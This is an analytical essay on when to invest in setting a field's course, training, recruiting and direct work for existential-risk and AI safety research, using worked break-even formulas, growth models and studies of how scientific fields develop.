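Early attempts can be informative even when they fail, but the lesson is ambiguous. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models a person who uses some resources to think up each possible approach to a problem and divides her effort among the approaches. Some approaches can never work. The problem may also be hard, in which case even a sound approach takes longer to succeed. So when an attempt hasn't succeeded, she can't tell whether she picked a bad approach or the problem is hard.

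In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a sound approach works twice as fast on an easy problem. If a researcher tries the first approach for about one unit of time and it fails, Wu's formulas give a 41% chance that it was sound and a 60% chance that the problem is hard. If a second approach also fails after the same amount of time, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%. The chance that the first approach was sound also rises slightly, to 43%, because the difficulty of the problem now explains more of its failure. The researcher then returns to both old approaches for a while before developing a third. The first approach is no more promising than it was before she tried the second, since a hard problem takes longer to solve. But a new approach has become less promising too, and developing one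 takes resources. If she had known from the start how hard the problem was, she would never have returned to an approach she had dropped.

A field that has made a few serious attempts therefore has some evidence about how hard its problem is, which helps it judge how long before the danger the main effort must begin. It should also keep records of the approaches it gave up, because later researchers may have reason to return to them. However, Wu's model doesn't show how much of this work should come early. The person in it has no deadline and is always working on the problem, so the model doesn't compare working with waiting. She also knows at once when she has succeeded, whereas safety researchers may not know whether a method works until someone relies on it in a dangerous system. They may learn less, then, from an early project that seems to have succeeded than from one that has plainly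 failed.

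## When is it worth setting a field's course early?

Course setting means working on a field's choice of problem. A wrong choice by a whole field, perhaps because the only training courses teach that problem, wastes the years of everyone who joins rather than those of a single researcher. Ord's example is effective altruists training specialists to fight one particular risk when they should be building up general-purpose labour. He counted his own essay as course setting because he wrote it to change what other people worked on.

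Correcting a field's course early is worth more because more of the field's work is still to come. Suppose a field of 100 people will run for 20 years, and the better course adds one unit of value per person-year. A correct switch in year 2 gains 1,800 units because 18 years remain, while the same switch in year 12 gains only 800. Bringing a correct switch forward by one year adds 100 units, which is more than one person could add by following the better course for a whole career.

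An early correction is also easier, because fewer people have trained for the wrong thing. The riverside town can easily move a flood wall while the wall is only a line on a map. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have less impact when they move away from their previous work, across fields and career stages. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that even people who change discipline when they apply for a PhD, before they have much expertise or reputation to lose, are at a disadvantage. Those who got in were also less likely to graduate. Changing discipline is a bigger step than changing topic within a field, so the disadvantage is probably smaller for most course corrections.

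### When the early choice may be wrong

Ord's essay treats nearsightedness as a problem for direct work and doesn't apply it to course setting. But people who choose a field's direction often need to know the same things as people who choose a research project, such as which risk matters most and what would help. If they choose early, they are more likely to choose badly, and a bad choice misdirects everyone else in the field too.

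Suppose the field can move in one of two new directions. One would produce one unit more benefit per person-year than the current direction, and the other one unit less. If people choose correctly 60% of the time in year 2, the expected gain over the remaining 1,800 person-years is 1,800 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 360 units. If they choose correctly 90% of the time in year 12, the expected gain over the remaining 800 person-years is 800 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 640 units. Waiting has the higher expected gain, even though it gives up ten years of possible benefit.

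To match the later choice, the choice in year 2 would have to be right about 68% of the time. The best date may also lie somewhere between the two. If accuracy rises by three percentage points a year, the field does best to choose around year 9, for an expected gain of about 680. (Accuracy will probably rise only if somebody does the exploratory research.)

Other assumptions give quite different answers:

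| Assumptions | Choose in year 2 | Choose in year 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 360 | 640 |
| A wrong switch does no harm | 1,080 | 720 |
| The field can choose again in year 12 at no cost | 840 | 640 |
| The field doubles every five years | 2,100 | 6,200 |
| The field doubles every five years, but only newcomers follow the new course | 1,600 | 2,800 |

If the field can reverse its choice with little loss, it should choose early. It gains 200 units on average in the first ten years, then chooses again with better information and gains the same 640 as a field that waited. Real reversals do involve some loss. If the early and later judgements go wrong independently, they will disagree 42% of the time, so choosing early is still better on average as long as a reversal loses less than about 480 units. That is nearly five units per person, or what each person would gain from five years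 on the better course.

Fast growth is a reason to wait before setting a field's course. A field that starts with 100 people and doubles every five years has about 530 by year 12, with most of its work still ahead. Following the wrong course while the field is small wastes little work compared with sending the many people who join later in the wrong direction.

But growth can also make a field's course harder to change. If everyone already in the field in year 12 carries on as before, the advantage of waiting shrinks (last row of the table). If newcomers also learn the old course from their teachers, the advantage disappears. In the growing field, waiting is worthwhile only if the late switch has at least a one-in-three chance of happening. In the field of constant size, the chance has to be at least 56%.

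### How long early choices last

The founders of American bioethics set a course that lasted for decades. Luke Muehlhauser draws on published histories to tell the story in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised ethical questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on, and a few theologians and philosophers took them up full-time. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, these people were available. They influenced early laws and rulings that still have an outsized effect.

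Much the same happened in teaching. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. They needed a textbook, and the one available was *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Generations of medical students therefore learned to argue from its four principles (autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm). Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists probably played a major role in all this by spending $10–20 million.

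The founders were lucky, though, that doctors had left the subject open to them. In Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over ethics, bioethicists had much less influence. Bioethicists' views have also changed. Early bioethicists tended to judge acts by duties and rules, while many of today's are openly utilitarian. Muehlhauser warns that the account might be substantially wrong, and we can't tell from one successful field how often founders' choices last.

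Citation records cover far more papers, but they measure attention rather than direction. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, studied 2,407 physics papers on the theory of networks, a field that had barely existed before the late 1990s. The first 10% of the papers had received 101 citations each on average, and the next 10% only 26. Newman explains the gap with a model in which authors tend to cite papers that others have already cited. If a paper appears after a fraction t of the field's papers, its expected number of citations is

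r × (t^(−1/(α − 1)) − 1)

where r and α are constants fitted to the data. For network theory they are 6.38 and 2.28. A paper that appears when the field has produced 1% of its papers can therefore expect about 226 citations, while one that appears halfway through can expect about five. The quality of the paper doesn't enter into the formula at all.

But Newman found no such advantage for early papers on stem cells in adult brains, apparently because that topic was a branch of an established field, where authors already had plenty to cite. People who hope to set a field's course by arriving first may need a field that is really new. Some late papers on networks were cited far more than the model predicts, so latecomers can still attract attention.

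Biologists' choice of which genes to study is closer to a choice of direction. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 sources of data on human genes. The genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 were 16% of the total but took up 49% of the literature in 2015, so an early gene got about five times as much attention as a later one. Habit explains only part of this, because some genes are easier both to find and to study. Stoeger and colleagues could predict much of the attention a gene received from its physical and biological properties alone, and *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* finds that neglected genes tend to be harder to investigate with standard methods. But adding the year of the first report made the predictions noticeably better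 (the rank correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.75), which suggests that when a gene was first reported also affects how much it is studied.

The pattern held at first even in an emergency. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that, early in the pandemic, scientists were overlooking genes that weren't already well studied, even when large experiments had linked them to the disease. Nobody could yet say how important the overlooked genes were.

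The best evidence on the influence of individuals comes from what happens when they die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their 3,076 subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose eminent scientists had lived. Relative to the comparison subfields, the dead scientists' collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield after the death, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The newcomers came mostly from other fields and drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, who doesn't seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. After the death, however, collaborators in powerful positions could sometimes keep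 a field closed.

These stars were leaders of their subfields but not necessarily founders, and the three economists caution against applying the results outside the life sciences. Still, the comparison is unusually convincing because publication trends were similar before the deaths. The 8.6% increase is modest, but it suggests that a respected leader can hold back new directions for as long as he or she is active, which may be 30 or 40 years.

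Leaders may also pass on their way of working. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) compares 87,840 scientists with their main advisers and finds that the scientists tend to resemble their advisers in how widely they explore different fields. The resemblance is stronger for an adviser's earlier students, so a founder's first students may be the most like the founder. Some of this could be selection, though, since students who like to explore may look for advisers who do too.

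Founders can also make it easier to change course. Rice Business' *Founder turnover can leave startups stranded* describes research by Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim in which start-ups that had lost a founder were much less likely to move into a new industry. A founder may be the only person with the standing to abandon the original plan. But unlike a company's founder, the founder of a research field can't order the change and can only try to persuade people.

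A field's size may matter as well as its age. Chu and Evans, in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, link growth in a field's number of papers to citations concentrating on an established canon. They concede they can't rule out that fields instead settle on a canon over time and grow because they have one.

### What people decide when they set a course

Some decisions about a field's course are much more exposed to nearsightedness than others. Deciding whether the next hundred recruits should work on AI or on engineered pandemics takes a good deal of knowledge about both risks, and the estimates may prove badly wrong ten years later. The choice between specialist and general labour is safer, because people can know that they are too ignorant to specialise without knowing which risk will matter. Ord's example is therefore a favourable one, and his case for early course setting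 is much stronger for a switch to flexible resources than for a switch from one technical programme to another.

People also set a field's course by writing down research problems. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers researchers lists of them. One problem is whether a theory of how AI models learn could predict the effect of particular training data on a model. A student looking for a thesis topic may take one of these problems. It is easier to revise the list than to redirect a student who has spent four years on a problem from it.

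People can also steer a field by defining it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simple view, on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, conflicts with the way many people in the field talk about it. A funder who accepts the simple view could support work on biased hiring software, while one who reserves the term for catastrophes would turn it down.

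Norms are probably the hardest part of a field to reverse, because people absorb them without deciding to. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes four ways the field's ideas develop and spread: online communities (including career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. One early norm was to work outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, this let researchers avoid academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

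Bad early norms may have held back two other fields. Muehlhauser notes that the first advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines) courted the public before doing much technical work, and belittled scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists then worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims are doubtful.

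### Settling too soon

In AI, symbolic systems, which manipulate symbols by explicit rules, looked like the right course early on. According to *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), their early successes crowded out interest in and funding for neural networks for decades. Those successes partly reflected the hardware, because the computers of the time were good at manipulating symbols. Today's leading systems are neural networks, so a group that had set the course of AI safety in 1970 on the best evidence available would probably have directed researchers to study the wrong kind of system.

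Simulations show how a community of sensible people can make this mistake. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), simulated scientists who strongly favour apparently successful theories converge on a narrow set of them and lose the variety they need to find better ones. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models scientists who like to act as their neighbours do, and finds that conformity generally makes a community less successful. Neither model measures how often real fields go wrong in this way, but both suggest that a field that moves everyone to the favoured course may lose its means of discovering that the course was wrong, in which case it would never reach the 90% accuracy assumed for year 12.

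The study of existential risk has itself so far not become completely uniform. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide its history into three waves, each with its own definitions, values and methods. The first was techno-utopian, the second grew out of effective altruism, and the third looks more at how global systems break down. The later waves joined the earlier ones without replacing them. *Democratising Risk*, which is critical of the techno-utopian approach, still calls it by far the most influential in the field. The founders' assumptions have lasted, but people who reject them also work in the field, so if the founders turn out to be wrong, there will already be researchers trained in other approaches.

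A field can also change course after a bad start, as the American conservative legal movement did. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for one of its funders, the Scaife Foundation, criticising almost everything the movement had built. He thought the movement's law firms were too close to local businesses, and that it should compete over ideas in the universities instead of pursuing short-term wins. By the 1990s, conservative foundations had moved their money to groups that worked as he recommended, and some of these won important Supreme Court cases. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser relies on, found that new organisations made the change, and that the old ones followed much later, if at all.

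The reversal took about a decade. It was possible because a few foundations funded much of the movement and were willing to hear that they had been wasting their money. When thousands of small donors fund a field, as in much of environmentalism, a single report is unlikely to redirect them. People in such a field have more reason to wait until they are fairly sure of its direction.

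## When is it worth training and recruiting before doing the work itself?

A person who is sure of her field's direction can start work at once or first spend time getting better at it. Ord counts training as self-improvement only if the gain lasts and needs little upkeep. Better time-management habits usually qualify, but learning this year's most popular software doesn't if another program replaces it next year.

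### The break-even for training

Suppose a researcher has T working years left before the danger arrives, and that training for one of them would raise her yearly output by a fraction g for the rest of her career. If she skips the training, she does T years' worth of work. If she trains, she does nothing useful in the first year and then works for T − 1 years at the higher rate. Training is the better choice if

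(T − 1) × (1 + g) > T, which is the same as g > 1 ÷ (T − 1)

If someone takes a one-year course with twenty years left, the course has to raise her output by about 5% to make up for the lost year. With five years left it has to raise it by 25%, and with two years left it has to double it. A course that lasts k years, taken with T years left, has to raise output by k ÷ (T − k) to break even. A three-month course taken with five years left therefore needs the same 5% gain as a one-year course taken with twenty years left, so short courses can make sense even when the danger is close.

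These figures depend heavily on Ord's two conditions. If the gain fades by a tenth each year, a researcher with twenty years left needs an initial gain of about 12% instead of 5%. If the gain lasts but she has to spend 5% of her time keeping it up, she needs about 11%.

Nobody knows T. Suppose the danger has a fixed chance of arriving each year, and the researcher would work for forty years if it never came. The formula for one year of training still holds if T is the number of years she can expect to work before the danger arrives. The last column allows for the chance that it arrives while she is still studying.

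| Yearly chance that the danger arrives | Expected working years (T) | Gain needed from one year of training | Gain needed from a five-year degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 3% | 14% |
| 2% | 28 | 4% | 21% |
| 5% | 17 | 6% | 35% |
| 10% | 10 | 11% | 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 25% | 205% |

A year of training is easy to justify in most of these rows. The case for a five-year degree depends much more on the date, and at a 20% yearly chance the degree would have to triple her output to be worthwhile.

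The chance that she leaves the field has the same effect as the chance that the danger arrives. If each is 5% a year, T falls from 17 to about 10, and the gain needed from a year of training rises from 6% to 11%. Training can also raise the chance that she leaves, since a degree that makes her a better safety researcher probably makes her more attractive to other employers.

The formula gives every year of work before the danger equal value. If nearsightedness makes this year's work worth only half as much as an average later year's, she gives up half as much by training, and the break-even halves. Ord writes in his 2026 essay that AI safety and governance are likely to be more neglected now than later, which is a reason to adjust in the other direction. If this makes her work this year worth twice as much as later work, the break-even doubles.

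### Should people do a PhD?

People who want to work on AI safety have argued at length about whether to train first, mostly over PhDs. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues against the degree and points out that it takes three to seven years depending on the country, which is a long time if AI may come soon. A reader commenting on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* objected that AI expected within ten years might arrive in nine years or in one, so nobody should wait five years before doing research. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future.

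The reply is right, but it doesn't show that the degree is worth it. Suppose there is an even chance that the danger arrives within ten years, which is about 7% a year. A five-year degree then has to raise a student's output by about 45%. But PhD students also do research, and if hers is half as useful as the work she would have done otherwise, the required gain halves to about 23%. Even that may be too much to expect for someone who could already get a research job, though the degree could easily be worth it for someone who couldn't. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* treats it as a mistake to start a PhD before checking whether you can go straight into the work, since many paths don't require the degree.

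According to the same piece, if AI comes soon, it will probably be because today's leading methods were enough, and those are harder to work on at a university than in a company. The degree may therefore add least to a student's output in the futures where she has least time to use it. The formula leaves out this possibility, and if it holds, a calculation based on the average gain overstates the value of the degree.

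*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* emphasises that a student can also leave early, which limits the loss if the degree goes badly or a better job comes up. The option to leave protects her less well against the danger itself, because she has to notice that the danger is close while there is still time to do something else, and Ord doubts that people will.

Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book, which he says takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of its value. That works for a benefit that arrives all at once in the fifth year, but the benefit of a degree is spread over the career that follows, which the danger may cut short. If the yearly chance is constant and adds up to 1 in 5 over five years, a student can expect about 14 working years after a five-year degree,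 or 41% of the 35 she would have had without the danger. Her expected career without the degree would also shrink, from 40 years to 19, so the degree's disadvantage is smaller than the 41% alone would imply. To make up for the years spent studying, the degree would have to raise her yearly impact by 32%, compared with 14% without the danger.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for the chance that AI comes first. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can stay ahead even after a large discount.

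There is some evidence that people train less when they expect to have less time. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compares people from families with Huntington disease, an inherited neurological disorder that shortens life. They all started with the same risk of the disease, but only some turned out to have the mutation. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. A 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with about 10% lower college attendance. This shows that people respond to a shorter horizon roughly as the theory predicts, but not whether they respond by the right amount.

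How much preparation is worthwhile also depends on career stage. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi 2026), Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, contrasts a new graduate with a senior government official. A few years of preparation could multiply the graduate's small influence, while another qualification would add little to the influence the official already has. Todd also thinks people can move into work on AI risk within months. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he advises people to ask when their own impact will peak instead of exactly when AGI will arrive, and believes there is still time to prepare under all but the most extreme forecasts.

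### Organisations that last

The same arithmetic applies when an organisation tries to improve itself. If an office of twenty people adopts a system that raises everyone's output by 4% but takes one person full-time to maintain, its total output falls slightly, because nineteen people at 104% do less than twenty at 100%.

Ord considers it particularly important to lower the chance that an organisation or movement collapses or loses its potential to grow. Suppose the office has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and better financial controls would cut this to 4%. Over ten years, the controls would add about 7 person-years of work, as much as a 4% rise in everyone's output. Over forty years, they would add about 54, as much as a 15% rise. The benefit grows quickly because an organisation that avoids collapse this year can keep working in later years.

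These figures assume that the staff of a failed organisation do no useful work afterwards. In practice many would find similar jobs, so the loss would be smaller. If a whole movement collapses, though, there may be no similar jobs, so people have more reason to spend time preventing that than keeping any one organisation alive.

### How much is one more worker worth?

Recruiting can have a much larger effect than training, because recruits can bring in others. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could very well produce a hundred extra hours of labour later. He expected a movement to grow exponentially, perhaps by more than 10% a year, and then level off once most of the people who were easy to reach or naturally interested had joined.

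In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. Membership was about doubling each year around 2015, and by 2026 more than 10,000 people had joined. Growth must have slowed a great deal in between, since doubling for eleven years would have multiplied membership by about two thousand. Ord credits the organization with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. That seems to overstate what recruiting achieved, since some members would presumably have given anyway.

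A simple model shows what a recruit adds when growth slows in this way. Suppose a field has 100 workers and can't grow beyond 10,000. If N is the number of workers, the field grows each year by

0.2 × N × (1 − N ÷ 10,000)

This is called logistic growth. The field grows by about 20% a year at first, and more slowly as it approaches the ceiling.

With 100 workers, the field is gaining 19.8 people a year, or one every 18 days. One extra recruit therefore puts the field 18 days ahead, and it stays 18 days ahead because its growth depends only on its size. The extra labour up to any date is those 18 days multiplied by the number of people the field has gained since the recruit joined. After ten years the field has about 695 workers, 595 more than at the start, so the recruit has added about 30 worker-years, including ten of her own.

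| Years until the danger arrives | Size of the field by then | Worker-years added by one recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 267 | 8 |
| 10 | 695 | 30 |
| 20 | 3,555 | 174 |
| 30 | 8,030 | 400 |
| No limit | 10,000 | 500 |

Whether Ord's hundred hours are realistic depends on the deadline and on how hard it is to recruit. If it takes five worker-years to bring in one person who wouldn't otherwise have joined, each hour of recruiting yields a hundred hours in the long run, but only six in the first decade and fewer than two in the first five years. Some of those hours must go to further recruiting to keep the field growing by 20% a year. If the deadline is uncertain, with a 5% chance each year that the danger arrives, the recruit adds about 167 worker-years on average instead of 500. With a 10% chance, she adds about 64.

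In this model, the long-run gain from a recruit equals the ceiling divided by the product of the field's present size and its initial growth rate. Here that is 10,000 ÷ (100 × 0.2), or 500 worker-years. A recruit adds 50 worker-years if she joins when the field has 1,000 workers, and 10 if she joins when it has 5,000. The latter gain is less than a full career because she mostly takes a place that somebody else would soon have filled. Recruiting is therefore much more valuable while a field is small compared with the size it could reach.

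If the field grew faster at first, by 40% a year, a recruit would add 87 worker-years in the first decade instead of 30, but only 250 in the long run. The field would reach its ceiling sooner even without her, so she would bring that date forward by fewer days. Ord warns that growing too fast could also dilute a movement, change its values or make it more likely to collapse.

If a movement will spend most of its time at its maximum size, Ord suggests thinking of its growth as self-improvement. An organisation that increases the amount it can raise each year from $10,000 to $1,000,000 has made a lasting gain, and the sooner it makes that gain, the more years it benefits.

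### Awareness and inclination

The logistic model takes the ceiling as given. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, models what determines it. In his model, each person has a level of awareness (how much she knows about the movement) and an inclination (how much she likes it, or would if she knew more). People who know a lot about the movement and like it make up its membership, while those who know a lot and dislike it may become active opponents. Both groups influence what everyone else thinks of it.

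Cotton-Barratt distinguishes *publicity*, which makes more people aware of a movement, from *advocacy*, which reaches fewer people but makes them like it more. If the movement's final size is fixed, recruiters can only help it reach that size sooner, and publicity is usually the faster way. The size might be fixed because almost everyone will eventually agree with the movement, or because it needs only a certain number of people to do its work.

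Cotton-Barratt values a recruit in this case by multiplying how far she brings forward the movement's growth by the number of people it has still to gain. Suppose a movement of 10,000 people is gaining ten a day and will reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits put its growth a day ahead, which is worth 90,000 person-days, or about 25 years of work for each recruit. If the movement will stop at 20,000 people, each recruit is worth only about two and a half years. If it will reach ten million, each is worth about 2,500 years. The value of a recruit therefore depends mostly on the movement's eventual size, which nobody can know early on.

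Many movements stop growing when nearly everyone has heard of them but only a minority approve. In those cases, recruiters can change how large the movement eventually becomes, as well as how soon it reaches that size. Since few people are keen enough to join, a small change in attitudes can have a large effect on membership. Cotton-Barratt supposes that inclination to join follows a bell curve in a population of a billion, and that only people at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average join, which gives about 72,000 members. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds 35,000.

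A stunt that attracts members can therefore do harm. In another of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a movement of 10,000 people is on course to grow to a million. A controversial stunt brings in 300 people, as many as the movement normally gains in a month, but permanently puts off 1% of those who might have joined. It looks like a success at first, because 1% of the current movement is only 100 people. But the movement eventually has 10,000 fewer people than it would have had, and twenty years after it stops growing, the stunt has prevented more than twice as much work as it created.

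An earlier deadline would change the result. Moving the growth curve forward by a month adds about 82,000 worker-years, while losing 10,000 people removes 10,000 worker-years a year once the movement has reached full size. The stunt is therefore a net gain if the danger arrives less than about eight years after that point. People who expect the danger soon have more reason to seek publicity, provided they are confident about the date. If they are wrong, the movement will spend decades dealing with the enemies they made.

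Cotton-Barratt also made a rough estimate for effective altruism in 2015. He put the movement at about 3,000 people, each doing about $5,000 worth of direct work a year, and valued each new member at about $300,000, or sixty years of an average member's direct work. He said he had basically pulled the numbers out of his head. The estimate also depends on the movement's expected final size, much of which comes from a small chance that it reaches tens of millions of people.

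Another reason the method probably overvalues recruits is that persuading people who were about to join anyway uses up part of the supply of likely members. Unless others replace them in that supply, the whole curve doesn't move forward. Cotton-Barratt thinks this can reduce a recruit's value by up to a factor of ten, which would cut the 500 worker-years in the logistic example to as few as 50.

In a foreword added in 2017, he wrote that he had also left out the effort of communicating and coordinating in a larger movement. Doubling a movement's size might add much less than double the value. For some problems, the best community might be quite small, made up mostly of the people best placed to help.

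### When members leave

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) adds money to the problem and allows for people leaving. The movement it models has labour and capital, and can use both for direct work or recruiting. Unspent capital earns a return, r. Members leave or die at a constant rate, while those who remain become more productive at a rate γ, as workers do in the wider economy. Each extra unit of direct work does less good than the one before, and η measures how quickly the benefit falls. When η is 1, returns are logarithmic.

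The main result applies only to a *patient* movement, which is one that satisfies

δ < r − γη

δ is the rate at which the movement discounts the future. It includes any preference for helping people sooner, plus the yearly chance that the movement loses its money, its values change or an existential catastrophe occurs. With a 5% return, 2% productivity growth and η equal to 1, a movement is patient if δ is below 3%. If a movement puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make its savings useless at 5%, it is not patient, even if its members don't mind waiting. In the online discussion, a reader added that donors can leave and take their money. That lowers the effective return on capital and makes the condition harder to meet.

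In a patient movement that follows the best plan, the number of members approaches a constant, and so do the shares of labour that go to direct work and to recruiting. Spending on both keeps growing, but at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to whichever of the two lets money replace labour more effectively. Sempere and Trammell also tentatively conclude that members should eventually stop "earning to give", or taking well-paid jobs in order to donate. Trammell had previously argued that earning to give would keep its value, but he concluded from the model that his argument was wrong.

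The number of members levels off because departures rise in proportion to the movement's size, while recruitment rises more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a movement loses 5% of its members a year. With 100 members, it recruits 60 people a year and loses five. Each time it doubles in size, it recruits 20 more people a year, so by the time it has 3,200 members it recruits 160 and loses 160, and it stops growing. If it could always buy more recruits with more money, it might never stop growing, and Sempere and Trammell acknowledge that their result depends on ruling this out.

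This changes the advice to recruit early, because a movement can't finish its recruiting and then turn entirely to direct work without shrinking. The movement of 3,200 people has to find 160 new members every year just to stay the same size. If the danger is only a few years off, a movement can let its numbers fall and put everyone on direct work, but it has to be right about when the danger will come.

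The model is a limited guide for people who work on existential risk. Its result describes the distant future, and it doesn't include any way for the movement to make a catastrophe less likely, which is the purpose of their work. It also leaves out research that makes later work more efficient. Sempere and Trammell list both omissions as gaps to fill.

### What if recruiters aren't the cause of growth?

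In the logistic example, all the growth comes from existing workers. Cotton-Barratt warns that enlarging a movement today may have a much smaller long-term effect if much of its growth comes from outside, perhaps from a new technology, a political event or a related movement. If outside causes bring in half of the first year's recruits, and the same number each year after that, one extra worker adds about 17 worker-years in the first decade instead of 30. If outside causes bring in all the recruits, the extra worker adds only her own ten worker-years.

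These cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a field that grows by 20% a year after a hundred recruitment talks might have grown almost as fast without them. One reader of Sempere and Trammell's model suggested that many effective altruists had found the movement through online material or by seeing its direct work, without anyone recruiting them. People who expect an event to bring in many newcomers may do better to prepare by writing courses or training supervisors than by recruiting a few people in advance.

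Direct work can also attract people. The reader of Ord's essay who defended learning by doing argued that interesting research draws in people who want to do research, while talking about it draws in those who like to talk. Cotton-Barratt went further. He thought a lack of direct work was a substantial obstacle to growing the existential risk field, so direct work that clearly helped was among the most valuable ways to grow it. He didn't see the same obstacle in global poverty, where charities could already point to proven interventions.

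Suppose the number of recruits is proportional to the square root of the product of the share of people recruiting and the share doing direct work. To grow as fast as possible, a field would still need half its people on direct work. With nine tenths of them recruiting, it would attract only 60% as many newcomers as with an even split. The formula is invented and the best split could be quite different, but if recruiters need results to show, the field will have to produce some early.

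A field that works for this reason may choose different projects than it otherwise would. Cotton-Barratt thought it was probably more important to demonstrate credible ways to help, and to explain their value, than to choose the projects with the largest short-term effect. A funder who follows this advice should prefer a modest result that outsiders can understand and check to a more useful one that only a few specialists can follow. This preference makes sense while the field is small and has decades to grow. With five years left, when a recruit adds only about eight worker-years, the funder should usually pay for the more useful result.

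## How do diminishing returns within a period change the balance?

If every hour of a given kind of work in a given period were worth the same, nobody would have a reason to divide their effort between periods or kinds of work. Suppose a foundation can pay for 100 person-years of direct work, either early or late, and late work is worth ten times as much. (The example uses money because labour can't be stored, and it ignores interest.) The foundation should spend everything late, even if late work were worth only 1% more. Likewise, if an hour of capacity building this year were always worth more than an hour of research this year, everyone should build capacity this year and do no research.

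Mixing early and late work makes sense because each extra worker in the same year adds less than the one before. For example, the tenth person to inspect the town's riverbank this week will mostly see cracks that the other nine have already found.

### The value of the last hour

When returns diminish, a planner should move hours from one use to another until the last hour is worth the same in each. If the last hour of late work adds more than the last hour of early work, moving an hour from early to late raises the total value. Each move also narrows the gap, because it lowers the value of the last late hour and raises that of the last early hour. A use should get no hours only if even its first hour is worth less than the last hour spent elsewhere.

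Let E and L be the person-years of early and late work that the foundation pays for, and suppose their total value is

E^λ + 10 × L^λ

The exponent λ measures how well people can work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many people do twice as much. If it is 0.5, output follows the square root of labour, so it takes four times as many people to do twice as much. For any λ below 1, the last early person-year and the last late one are worth the same when

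L ÷ E = 10^(1 ÷ (1 − λ))

With square-root returns, the best ratio of late to early labour is 100 to 1, so the foundation should pay for about one early person-year and 99 late ones. If value instead rises with the logarithm of each period's labour, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the ratio is 10 to 1 and the early share rises to about 9%. The table gives the best early share under other assumptions.

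| How a period's output rises with its labour | Late work worth 2 times as much | 3 times as much | 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 0.75 | 6% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| λ = 0.2 | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Logarithm | 33% | 25% | 9% |

If the ratio is ten, as Ord guesses, early direct work gets only a small share in every row. But if the value of an hour grows steadily, a gap of twelve years gives a ratio of only two or three, and early work gets a 10 to 20% share with square-root returns. With those returns, a foundation that ignores the rule and spends everything late loses about 0.5% of the possible value if late work is worth ten times as much as early work, and about 11% if it is worth twice as much.

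The same rule applies to a choice between two kinds of work in one year. Suppose a field has 100 people this year, and that o direct workers produce ln(1 + o) units of value while m capacity builders produce 10 × ln(1 + m), where ln is the natural logarithm. The first capacity builder is then worth ten times as much as the first direct worker. The last of each are worth the same when

1 ÷ (1 + o) = 10 ÷ (1 + m)

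Since o and m add up to 100, o is about 8.3. So about eight people should do direct work and 92 should build capacity.

If all 100 workers built capacity, the hundredth would add only 0.1 units, while the first direct worker would add about 0.7. Any number of direct workers from 1 to 29 gives a higher total than none, so the field can be far from the best split and still do better than if everyone built capacity.

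At the best split, the average capacity builder adds nearly twice as much as the average direct worker (0.49 units against 0.27). Comparing only these averages could lead someone to move the eight researchers to capacity building too, which would lower the total. Ord's suggestion that early research may be worth a tenth as much as late research is ambiguous in the same way. If he is comparing the last hour of work at each date, the field should put off more of its research. If he is comparing equal amounts of work at the two dates, as in the foundation's case, some research should still happen now.

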